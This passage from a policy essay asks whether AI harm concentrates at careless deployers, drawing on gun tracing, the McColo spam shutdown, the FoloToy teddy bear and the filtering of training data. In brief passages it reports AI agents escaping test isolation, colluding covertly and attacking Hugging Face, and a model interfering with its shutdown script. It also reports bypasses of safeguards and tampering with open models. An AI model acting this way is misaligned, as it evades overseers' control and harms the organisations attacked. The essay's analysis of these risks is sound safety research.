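Even taken at face value, the results do not imply that a few careless firms cause most of the harm. Suppose one firm in ten gives its agent vague instructions and the breach rates match the experiment. Those firms would account for only about 27 percent of the breaches, because the other firms are nine times as numerous and still fail in 4 runs out of 15. If half of all firms gave vague instructions, they would account for about 76 percent, but they would not be a small group. Harm concentrates in a few companies only if they are much worse than the rest or handle much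 more of the use. If carelessness is as routine among small firms as Voroshilov believes, the harm will be spread widely.

A deployer's circumstances can matter as much as its effort. When Voroshilov changed the contact records so that very few people had consented, the agent dropped the consent condition in all 15 runs, because that added the most recipients. With other records, it kept that condition and dropped the one about professional investors. Two firms that give the same agent the same instructions could therefore break different rules because their contact records differ.

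### Industries where somebody counted the harm

Some older industries have records of the harm itself. When American police recover a gun, they can ask the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) to trace it to the dealer that first sold it. Hausman reports ATF's figures for 1998 in the trade magazine *Small Arms Review*, and they show that only 14 percent of dealers had any guns traced to them. About 1,000 dealers, or 1.2 percent, had ten or more. These dealers accounted for well over half of all traces to dealers, and about 330 of them accounted for roughly 40 percent of all such traces.

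These figures aren't adjusted for how many guns each dealer sold, so they don't prove that a few bad dealers arm criminals, as people often claim. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that 10 percent of the state's dealers had sold 95 percent of its crime guns. Adjusting for sales volume made this concentration much less stark, though some remained.

The same 95 percent figure is consistent with very different markets. If the top tenth of dealers make 90 percent of all sales, a gun they sell is about twice as likely to become a crime gun as one sold by another dealer. If they make only half of all sales, a gun they sell is 19 times as likely to become one. A list of the AI deployers with the most reported incidents would be ambiguous in the same way, and the largest companies would probably be at the top.

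Size also explains only part of the pattern for guns. *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* followed handguns sold in California from 1996 to 2021 and analyzed several factors together. A gun was more likely to turn up in a crime if its dealer sold more guns, had a higher share of past sales denied, or had sold a higher share of crime guns the year before. Differences between dealers therefore persisted from one year to the next.

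Those differences may not reflect how careful the dealers are. A dealer with many denied sales may attract many buyers whom the law bars from owning guns, and checks stopped at least some of them. Likewise, an AI deployer that logs many blocked requests could have good filters, many dangerous users, or both.

Some of the risk came from the product or from events after the sale. Handguns from low-cost manufacturers were about 1.7 times as likely as others to turn up in a crime at any given time, and guns reported stolen were about nine times as likely as guns not reported stolen. A trace leads back to the first dealer even if a thief took the gun from a careful owner years later. ATF's *Commerce in Firearms in the United States* (2000) devotes a section to the limits of tracing.

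Spam provides evidence from an intervention, which showed how much a single company had contributed. In November 2008 two internet carriers cut off McColo, a web-hosting company in California, after Brian Krebs of *The Washington Post* showed them evidence of criminal activity on its network. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two-thirds or more almost at once, though it later recovered. McColo ran far fewer than two-thirds of the world's servers, so its size cannot explain the drop.

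McColo's computers controlled botnets, networks of infected computers in homes and offices around the world, and these botnets sent most of that spam. A count by sending machine would have spread the harm across a huge number of careless computer owners, while a count by control server put most of it at one company. A fraud that uses AI also passes through a chain, which might include a model's developer, a deployer, a messaging service and a bank. Harm could be concentrated at one of these points and spread out at another.

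In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues compared the links in such a chain. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, visited the sites, and attempted 120 purchases to find out which companies each sale depended on. Three banks handled the payments for 95 percent of the drugs, software and replica goods that the spam advertised. Domain registration and web hosting were spread over many more companies.

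The spam banks fit premise 1 best. They handled a far larger share of spam payments than of ordinary card payments, so their size alone doesn't explain their prominence. They may have failed to check their customers or knowingly accepted risky ones, but their care level is the same either way, because it counts only what a company blocks.

Few banks were willing to take card payments for spammers. Misusers of open-weight models face no such shortage, because anyone with suitable hardware can run one, and 175,000 people or organisations left a server open by mistake or by choice. With so many options, each deployer may account for only a small part of the harm. When a few cloud platforms resell a closed model, misusers are closer to the position of the spammers, who had few banks to choose from.

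The spammers had also chosen those banks, so the concentration arose partly because they were free to move. Accidents don't involve such a choice, so only differences in care, use and severity can concentrate them.

### Harm from developers' own services

Some of the largest recorded harms came from developers running their own models. People who worry about the weakest deployer usually think instead of an outside company that the developer hardly knows. Such companies do exist, including makers of AI toys that discussed sex with testers.

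In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by the company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. xAI had developed and ran the model, and it owned the network on which the images spread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

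The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), a letter to regulators dated 5 January, blames "foreseeable and purposeful choices by individuals at the company". It points out that xAI's separate image app had made it harder to use photographs of real people. The bot on X, however, let users do so in a public feed. A company can therefore be more careful with one product than another, and a company-wide average would hide the dangerous one.

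The Grok case partly supports premise 1, because xAI was fulfilling requests that most large AI companies refuse. It does not support the advice based on that premise. Stricter vetting of outside deployers would have prevented none of these images, because the careless deployer was xAI, the developer itself.

The harm a deployer does depends heavily on how many requests it receives. A service that receives a million harmful requests a day and fulfils 1 percent of them does ten times the damage of a hobbyist's website that receives 1,000 a day and fulfils them all. A regulator with time to investigate only one should investigate the large service.

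In July 2026, harm came from a developer's internal testing, with no customer involved. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly secure internal environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The break-in counts as an accident because nobody at OpenAI intended it.

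There have been other such attacks. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, reports that AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of company and government systems in 2026. These companies do more than most to screen their public services, but that screening does not help if the isolation around a test fails. A defender of premise 1 can fairly reply that the developers were the careless deployers during those tests. But then a developer cannot assume that the least careful deployer is someone else.

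Deliberate misuse also happens on the developers' own services. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusers since February 2024. These users had accounts with companies that employ investigators to look for them, so they did not need a careless reseller or a stolen model.

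Such reports cannot show what share of AI misuse takes place on developers' own services, because each company sees only the misuse on its own service. A spammer who downloads a model and runs it at home will not appear in any of them. In one of OpenAI's cases from February 2026, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a covert campaign against the government's critics abroad. OpenAI learned of the wider campaign because the user described it to the chatbot, and might have seen nothing if the user had written the reports without help.

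The reports also overrepresent misuse at careful companies, because a company that looks hard for abuse finds more of it, and one that publishes its findings appears in more news stories than one that keeps no logs. Ranking deployers by reported misuse could therefore put some of the most careful near the top. The Ollama scan has the opposite bias, since it covers only servers left open. The two can't be added together to estimate the whole market, because the reports count abusers and the scan counts machines.

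### Forecasts of catastrophic harm

There is no data on how often mass-casualty attacks are carried out with AI. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, offers a forecast instead. In a pre-mortem, people assume that a disaster has happened and work out what would have led to it. This one covers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions. It does not include deployers among the groups whose mistakes it covers.

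Stephen Casper told Pazzanese that he and his co-authors call an attack major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They expect the AI involved to be an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

The two possibilities have different implications for premise 1. A poorly safeguarded closed model would be mainly its developer's failure, as with Grok. With open weights, attackers could run the model themselves and wouldn't need a negligent company to sell them access. They would then be its least careful deployers, with a care level of zero. The developer's mistake would be releasing the model, and a distributor's might be continuing to host it.

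This prediction rules out only an attack using a well-safeguarded closed model. It could also be hard to test, because after an attack many people would conclude that the model's safeguards must have been poor. The prediction would be more informative if independent testers rated the main models' safeguards beforehand.

Tests of the largest services give some reason to expect harm from their use. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Juelich, who also co-wrote the pre-mortem, interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who said the group had been using AI for years.

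Investigators who obtain a plan from a chatbot have not shown that it would lead to an attack, or that it would help a terrorist more than a library or a search engine would. The finding still matters for harms that require only one success. If four of the most widely used chatbots will each produce a usable plan, an attacker has little need to find a less careful deployer. The least careful deployer would matter more for help that the large services reliably refuse to give.

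## Do blocked misusers and deployers move elsewhere?

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can give up, reword the request or try another service. Premise 2 depends on how many users try another service and succeed there. Criminologists have studied such displacement for decades, because burglars and car thieves may also respond to better security by choosing other targets.

Displacement takes three forms in AI. A user can *change deployer*, as when a fraudster refused by one company's chatbot tries another company's product. A deployer can *change supplier* by replacing the model inside its product. A misuser can also *change to an open model* and run it privately, where no company can refuse their requests. The developer might prevent the first by holding all its API customers to the same standard, but it has no control over other suppliers or downloaded models.

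Premise 2 is about people seeking help with misuse, but switching suppliers matters for accidents too. If a developer cuts off a careless company, the company can switch to a different model and its product can go on making harmful errors.

### The FoloToy teddy bear

Kumma, a teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy sold for $99, is a well-documented example. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. They bought four AI toys but fully tested only three, because the fourth could not keep an internet connection. Besides Kumma, they fully tested Miko 3, a small robot, and Grok, a plush rocket by Curio that has no connection with xAI's chatbot of the same name.

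The researchers asked each toy about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, in both short exchanges and conversations of ten minutes to an hour. With the user's age set to five, Curio's rocket declined most questions about dangerous objects but suggested where to find plastic bags. Miko 3, at the same setting, suggested where to find plastic bags and matches. Kumma, which had no age setting, suggested where to find plastic bags, matches, knives and pills.

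The toys differed more in long conversations. All three tended to deflect questions about mature topics at first, though Kumma often gave some information before changing the subject. As conversations went on, Kumma described sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones itself. Curio's rocket stayed within its limits. Miko 3 remembered so little that a long conversation was hardly possible, which also left fewer openings for unsuitable topics.

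Adults ran these tests and sometimes pressed the toy persistently, and Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. The toys' answers also varied between attempts. The tests therefore show what Kumma could say to a child, but not how often it did.

The better-behaved toys may have used the same supplier. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's information, and Murray and colleagues think at least three of the toys relied partly on some version of ChatGPT. If so, the toymakers' own safeguards probably account for much of the difference in behavior. The comparison cannot prove this, because Curio and Miko did not make clear which models their toys used.

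The AI teddy bear Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose other models on a web page. With GPT-4o, it told PIRG's researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and held sexually explicit conversations. With Mistral Large, from the French developer Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match, while warning that matches are for adults. Landymore, in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market*, attributes the answers about knives and pills to Mistral's model, but PIRG's own report attributes them to GPT-4o. Kumma gave unsuitable answers with both models, but PIRG did not publish a full set of identical tests on them, so its results do not establish which was safer.

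### The suspension and the return to sale

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules (Landymore, *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*). FoloToy first promised to withdraw only the Kumma bear, but then paused sales of all its products and began a safety audit. OpenAI told Veltman that it monitors API use and applies the same rules to every developer (*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025). But it confirmed this suspension only after an outside group had bought and tested the bear.

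FoloToy later described the pause as voluntary. The company also pointed out that neither of the other two toymakers in the report had suspended sales, according to Must Share News' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*. But FoloToy had just lost its default model, according to Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended*, and its other toys appeared to use GPT-4o too. It may have had to stop selling them until it found a replacement.

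On 24 November, 11 days after PIRG's report, FoloToy announced that it was resuming sales after a week of review and testing. RJ Cross, who co-wrote the report, told Landymore that a week seemed short, but that what mattered was whether the toys now behaved better.

Reports conflict on which model the bear used after its return. FoloToy's website still named GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*. The page where customers choose a model offered two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, concluded from this that the suspension seemed to be over, but could not establish which model was the default. By 27 November the website named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, the news agency AFP reported in Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based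 FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025).

OpenAI never confirmed that it had restored access. When PIRG revisited the subject in March 2026, FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, but OpenAI said FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore gives three possible explanations in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. FoloToy's claim could be false, the company could have opened an account under another name, or it could be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. In the last case, the GPT-5.1 label would still be wrong, because OpenAI has not published the weights for GPT-5.1.

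The account of a move to Coze best fits OpenAI's statements, and FoloToy may not have updated the text that mentioned GPT-4o. But Coze is a platform for building chatbots, so its name does not identify the model inside the bear.

It is also hard to say whether the change made Kumma safer. FoloToy reports in *Building AI Toys for Families* that PIRG tested the bear again and found it "better behaved". By then FoloToy had tightened its rules on topics and added safeguards on its servers that customers could not alter. If it also changed the model, the second test cannot separate the effect of the new supplier from that of the new safeguards. Combs (2025) reports in *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns* that PIRG remained worried about the wider industry.

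### What the bear's return shows about displacement

OpenAI cut FoloToy off within a day of the report, but that kept the bear off the market for less than two weeks. The suspension may still have done some good by giving FoloToy a reason to improve its safeguards. But the bad publicity also gave it a reason, and the two came so close together that their effects cannot be separated.

FoloToy could change supplier more easily than most deployers. Kumma's owners could already switch between models, and the company says its toys do not depend on any one provider. A deployer that has fine-tuned a model and built its product around it would have to redo much of that work to switch.

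The Kumma bear's return supports only part of premise 2. It shows that a blocked deployer can find another supplier, but the parents who bought Kumma were not looking for a careless toy, and there is no evidence that the new supplier was less careful than OpenAI. It is also a single case, which attracted attention partly because the product came back. A company that lost access to a model and quietly abandoned its product would be much less likely to make the news.

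Another careless toymaker can also replace a blocked one. A year after the PIRG report, the BBC tested a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a reply meant for someone at risk of self-harm. Nobody could find out who made the toy, according to Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, counted at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

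*Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Amazon began removing many AI toys and introduced safety checks for new ones. A retailer's ban applies whichever model a toy contains, so a toymaker cannot avoid it by changing model supplier. The toymaker can still sell elsewhere, though. FoloToy, for example, sold Kumma through its own website.

### How often offenders move on

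Studies of ordinary crime give some idea of how often offenders move to another target when one becomes harder to attack. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention measures. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the 574 observations where it could have. In 27 percent, crime also fell in places or forms that the measure had not targeted. When crime moved to other places, the increase there was usually smaller than the original reduction.

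A small obstacle can stop an offender who acts on impulse. In 1980 West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet, so a thief who hadn't brought one risked being stopped. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, found that motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000 over the same period, and bicycle thefts fell.

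These findings from crime prevention probably understate how often blocked AI misusers move elsewhere. A burglar who moves to another district has to learn its streets and risks being noticed, while an AI misuser can open another chatbot in a minute. Evaluations of crime prevention also tend to look for displacement nearby, so they can miss offenders who moved further away or took up a different crime.

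Partial displacement can still matter a great deal. In the earlier example of 100 deployers, the 99 careful ones refuse 9,801 of 10,000 harmful requests when misusers are spread evenly across deployers. Suppose some of the people they refuse then try the careless deployer once, and it fulfils 80 percent of their requests, as before.

| Share of refused misusers who try the careless deployer | Total success rate | Careful deployers' refusals that still prevent harm | Careless deployer's share of all successes |
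|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 100% | 45% |
| 10% | 9.6% | 92% | 90% |
| 25% | 21.4% | 80% | 95% |
| 50% | 41.0% | 60% | 98% |
| All | 80.2% | 20% | 99% |

If a quarter of the refused misusers move, four-fifths of the refusals still prevent harm, so the careful deployers' work is far from wasted. Yet the success rate is 12 times what it would be if nobody moved, and nearly all the successes occur at one company. Displacement can therefore be as limited as it often is in studies of crime and still leave the least careful deployer responsible for most of the harm. (The 25 percent in the table is a share of people, so it should not be equated with Guerette and Bowers' 26 percent, which is a share of observations.)

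### What holds misusers back

A blocked misuser has to find a careless deployer. Some will give up before finding one, unless a published list of unfiltered services makes the search unnecessary.

The model a blocked misuser switches to may be worse, which matters more for a complicated cyberattack than for a spam email. Some misusers will therefore keep trying to get past the better model's safeguards instead of switching.

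Running an open model takes some skill and suitable hardware. Ollama makes small models easy to run at home, but the most capable open models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. A misuser can rent a server to run one, or just move to another deployer that already hosts it.

Payment and identity checks can slow people who need a new account, but they do little if a different email address and bank card are enough to open one. PIRG found that most of the large developers it tried asked for little more than that. Checks work better when few companies can provide the service, as with the three banks that handled most spam payments.

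All these obstacles affect casual misusers more than determined ones. Developers that count the people who stop after a refusal may therefore overestimate how much serious harm they have prevented, because those who continue are likely to be the most capable.

### How spam recovered after McColo

Displacement can take months even online, as it did after the closure of McColo, a hosting company whose computers controlled much of the world's spam. Its customers lost contact with hundreds of thousands of infected computers in November 2008. As a fallback, infected machines in one network, Srizbi, could calculate new web addresses to check for instructions. The security company FireEye worked out the method and registered some of the addresses first, but stopped after about two weeks because of the expense. The criminals then registered the next addresses and regained control of many machines.

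That revival did not last long either, because the new control servers soon went offline, but other networks grew in Srizbi's place. Google, which filtered email for businesses, reported that spam was back to its old volume by the second half of March 2009, about four months after the shutdown.

Spam eventually returned to its earlier volume, so displacement was complete by that measure, but the shutdown still reduced spam for months. If spam fell by two-thirds and then rose steadily back to its earlier level over four months, the shutdown prevented about 40 days' worth of the world's normal spam. The spammers also had to spend time and money rebuilding their networks.

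Spammers had a strong financial reason to return, and so did FoloToy, with the Christmas shopping season approaching. FoloToy came back much sooner. It needed only a new supplier for an existing product, whereas the spammers had lost control of the machines that sent their spam.

### The substitution objection

Critics of strict release policies argue that a misuser can switch models if an equally capable one is available elsewhere. The least careful deployer of any such model then sets the risk, and one developer's strictness changes little.

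Suppose one developer persuades all its deployers to block 99 percent of requests for help with fraud. A second developer publishes the weights of an equally good model, and a fraudster who can run it faces no filter. If the first developer's deployers start blocking 99.9 percent of these requests, this fraudster's chances stay the same. The same reasoning is behind the use of marginal risk as a test for releases.

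The objection that blocked misusers and deployers will move elsewhere is convincing for harms that older models can already assist. Spam, romance scams and explicit conversations with a toy do not require the latest model. Every new release adds to the possible suppliers for these harms. If developers later agreed to be stricter, the open models already released would still be in circulation.

The argument that blocked misusers will move elsewhere is weaker when the best closed models can do something that open ones cannot. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models caught up with the best closed ones after about three months on average. Even after the release of Kimi K3, the leading open models were still some months behind at the end of 2026. Such estimates combine many tests of general ability, so the delay for a particular dangerous task could be much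 shorter or longer.

A developer's strictness can reduce harm even if every misuser will eventually have a substitute, provided defenders use the delay. Suppose a new closed model can find a certain kind of software flaw, and an open model can find the same flaws three months later. If companies need two months to repair their systems and the developer prevents misuse during that time, the repairs will be finished before the open model arrives. If repairs take six months, attackers who have to wait for the open model have three months to exploit the flaws instead of six.

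The difficulty of switching adds to this benefit. An equally capable model does not help a misuser who has never heard of it or cannot run it. Thieves deterred from stealing motorcycles by the helmet fines could have stolen cars instead, but few did. The objection that blocked misusers will move elsewhere is therefore strongest for organised misusers seeking help that open models already give well.

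The objection also works badly as advice when every developer follows it. If five developers offer equally capable models through APIs, each can argue that tightening its own rules is pointless while the other four remain lax. If all five accept this argument, none will act, even though together they could reduce misuse considerably.

If only one developer's model has a capability, a misuser blocked by one deployer has to find a less careful deployer of the same model. The risk then depends mostly on the least careful deployer and on the developer's ability to make that deployer improve or cut it off.

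## Can the developer hold every deployer to a minimum?

OpenAI cut off FoloToy, but only after an outside group had bought the bear and talked to it. A minimum level of care would work earlier, by blocking some share of harmful requests and errors at every deployer, including one that makes no effort. According to Premise 3, a developer cannot impose such a minimum after release.

Whether it can depends on which safeguards reach a deployer that adds none of its own.

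| Safeguard | Closed model through an API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's filters | Apply to every request | Absent |
| Trained-in refusals | Present, and the developer can repair them | Present until somebody changes the model |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Missing unless the user supplies it | Missing unless somebody supplies it or trains the model further |
| Updates | Reach every deployer at once | Reach only those who install them |
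| Terms of use | The developer can suspend violators | Somebody has to take violators to court |

A cloud platform that resells a closed model can provide the same protection as the developer's own API if its contract requires it to run the filters.

### The minimum that an API provides

In the earlier example of 100 deployers, 40.5 percent of harmful requests succeeded when half the misusers went to the careless deployer. If the developer adds a filter on its own servers that catches 95 percent of harmful requests, whichever deployer they come through, the success rate falls to about 2 percent. The careless deployer still accounts for nearly 99 percent of the successes, so the harm is as concentrated as before. But even if that deployer switched off all its own safeguards, it could fulfil at most 5 percent of the harmful requests it received.

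A shared filter also lets a misuser who finds one gap exploit it at every deployer. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, needed six hours of expert work to find a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so outsiders have only OpenAI's statement as evidence of the fix.

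If the repair worked, it protected every deployer at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

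The minimum is harder to maintain when a developer lets API customers fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers used fine-tuning to weaken a hosted model's safeguards, so a developer that sells this service has to check how customers use it.

### What the developer's filter cannot know

The developer's filter checks the text of the model's inputs and outputs, but some harms depend on facts that this text may not contain.

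A frank answer about sex may be suitable for an adult but not for a five-year-old, even if both ask in the same words. An API request from a toy identifies the toymaker's account but not the end user's age. A developer can require toymakers to state that their users are children, but a careless toymaker may not do so.

The product's purpose matters too. A question about the largest safe dose of a painkiller is routine in a reference tool for nurses but may be a warning sign in a chat service for people in distress. If the deployer's instructions do not mention the purpose, the filter has to infer it from the conversation.

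Tools also make a minimum harder to enforce, as Voroshilov's simulated asset manager shows. An email with quarterly results looks harmless, but in that experiment it was a breach because of who received it. When nobody had written down the conditions for contacting people, the developer's filter would have had no rule to apply. The developer may also be unable to tell whether a tool named "send" reaches one colleague or 220 clients.

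A filter may catch very few of these harms, and the result again depends on how careful the deployer is. The developer can set conditions in its contract and suspend a deployer that breaks them, but it first has to learn of the breach from its logs or from a group like PIRG.

### What an open model loses without guardrails

In Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, guardrails reduced how often the model interfered with its shutdown script from 40 to 12 percent of the relevant cases. The guardrails therefore prevented about 70 percent of the interference, which is a care level of 70 percent against this behaviour.

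Concordia AI also compared the August version with its April predecessor and with three rivals: GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The model was at least as safe as the comparable open models when it had guardrails, but broke safety rules much more often without them. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the leading models in all five areas tested, but Concordia warns that a less capable model is not necessarily safer in use.

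The unguarded figures describe a deployer that runs the model as published and adds nothing. They are not a worst case, because Concordia ran its tests through an API and did not alter the weights. The guarded figures depend on who hosts the model. NVIDIA (2026) began offering V4 Pro on its own service, under its own terms of use, 11 days after the weights appeared. A deployer that objects to DeepSeek's filters can buy access to the same model from another company, whose filters may be stricter or looser.

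The model's trained-in refusals remain once the filters are gone, but they do not reliably survive tampering. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers in a study led by Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI could tamper with all 21 leading open-weight models they tested.

Refusals are still useful against carelessness. A small firm that downloads a model to answer customers' emails has no reason to remove them, and will probably keep whatever protections the model came with. But Premise 3 is about *every* deployer, including a misuser who downloads the weights.

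### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer does not have to rely on the deployer if the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch on text with certain biology removed. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves.

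Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on all the text, and the others on filtered versions of it.

The filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". More than 90 percent of documents passed and stayed in the training data. The program sent those with two or more listed terms to a classifier, a small model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained to tell biothreat-related text from ordinary biology. The classifier kept many harmless documents that the blocklist alone would have removed. Running it took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the language model.

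They compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which were 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4 percent in a final phase that used more specialised text. The weak filter worked the same way in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 5 percent.

The models' knowledge was hard to measure because always choosing the longest of four answers could score 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test for this kind of biology, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. They also ran a harder version that never showed the model the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as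 random guessing. They did somewhat better on the multiple-choice questions, but still worse than the unfiltered model. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not appear to decline.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether someone could restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, in up to 10,000 steps. The models' scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Training the filtered models further on unrelated text, as a company might do to adapt a model to its business, did not restore the knowledge.

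O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run more. They expect good training material to be the main obstacle. Their own material came from a project that had cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be much harder to assemble. They did not test how much material an attacker would need.

The researchers also tried training the models on false biology, hoping that wrong information would be harder to correct than missing information. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them, perhaps because any text that resembled biology helped the models guess.

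### How well filtering has worked since

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), a team at Anthropic, filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. This cut the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by about a third and preserved its useful capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues achieved a much larger reduction on their harder test, though they used different models and questions.

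Filtering sometimes works less well than that. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss. They could not say exactly why results differ so much, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering.

Filtering training data is difficult partly because a few dangerous sentences can appear in an otherwise useful document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's ability in the neighbouring field of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced ability in biology less than removing documents did.

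The effect also grew with model size, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams.

The trend is encouraging, because larger models could have turned out to be better at learning from the little that a filter misses. But even the largest of these models was far smaller than the systems that raise concerns about weapons, and Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear whether bigger models will need more extensive filtering.

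Other researchers are trying to avoid deleting data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes confining unwanted knowledge to one part of a model so that the developer can remove that part. So far the method has worked only as a proof of concept on small models, with Spanish and Wikipedia's biology articles as the unwanted knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) leaves dangerous knowledge in the model but trains the model to use it only when a special marker is present. The developer never gives public API users the marker. This safeguard is for hosted models, since a developer cannot withhold anything from someone who has the whole model.

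Commercial practice can be much simpler. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from the new model's training text. It leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

### What a filtered model can still do

A model that has not learned a fact can still use it if the prompt includes a document containing it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the summary of the right scientific paper. When they included the summary, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, reduced this ability. But no defence they tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied documents.

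In 2025, O'Brien and his coauthors thought that documents supplied to a model were a limited problem, because a person who could find the right papers could also read them without a model. O'Brien (2026) now considers this a mistake, made because they were thinking of that summer's chatbots. He already knows how to program, yet AI agents that run his experiments around the clock help him enormously. An attacker with the right papers could benefit from agents in the same way.

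The University of Oxford (2025) quoted Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstated the results, since further training did raise the scores. O'Brien worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" and writes that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models. He thinks a lasting solution would have to stop a model from learning the dangerous material later or reasoning about it when somebody supplies it, and that nobody yet knows how to do this.

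Another objection, from a reader of O'Brien's earlier summary of the experiments, is that a capable model might work out dangerous facts from ordinary physics and chemistry. The small models in these experiments were probably not capable enough to test this. The objection becomes more plausible as models improve, and removing all the underlying science would make them much less useful.

Programming already presents this problem. A model that can repair security flaws must be able to recognise them, so it can also help an attacker find them. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro could help users discover and exploit vulnerabilities, although it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and leave open whether it can separate offensive hacking from defence. Filtering out all of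 programming would remove one of the main reasons people pay for these models.

Some developers are nevertheless trying to limit their models' hacking skills. In the discussion of O'Brien's post, one participant cites a Reuters report that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, had curbed a new model's hacking ability. The participant notes that Moonshot said it had filtered the training data, but considers the results on its private tests weak.

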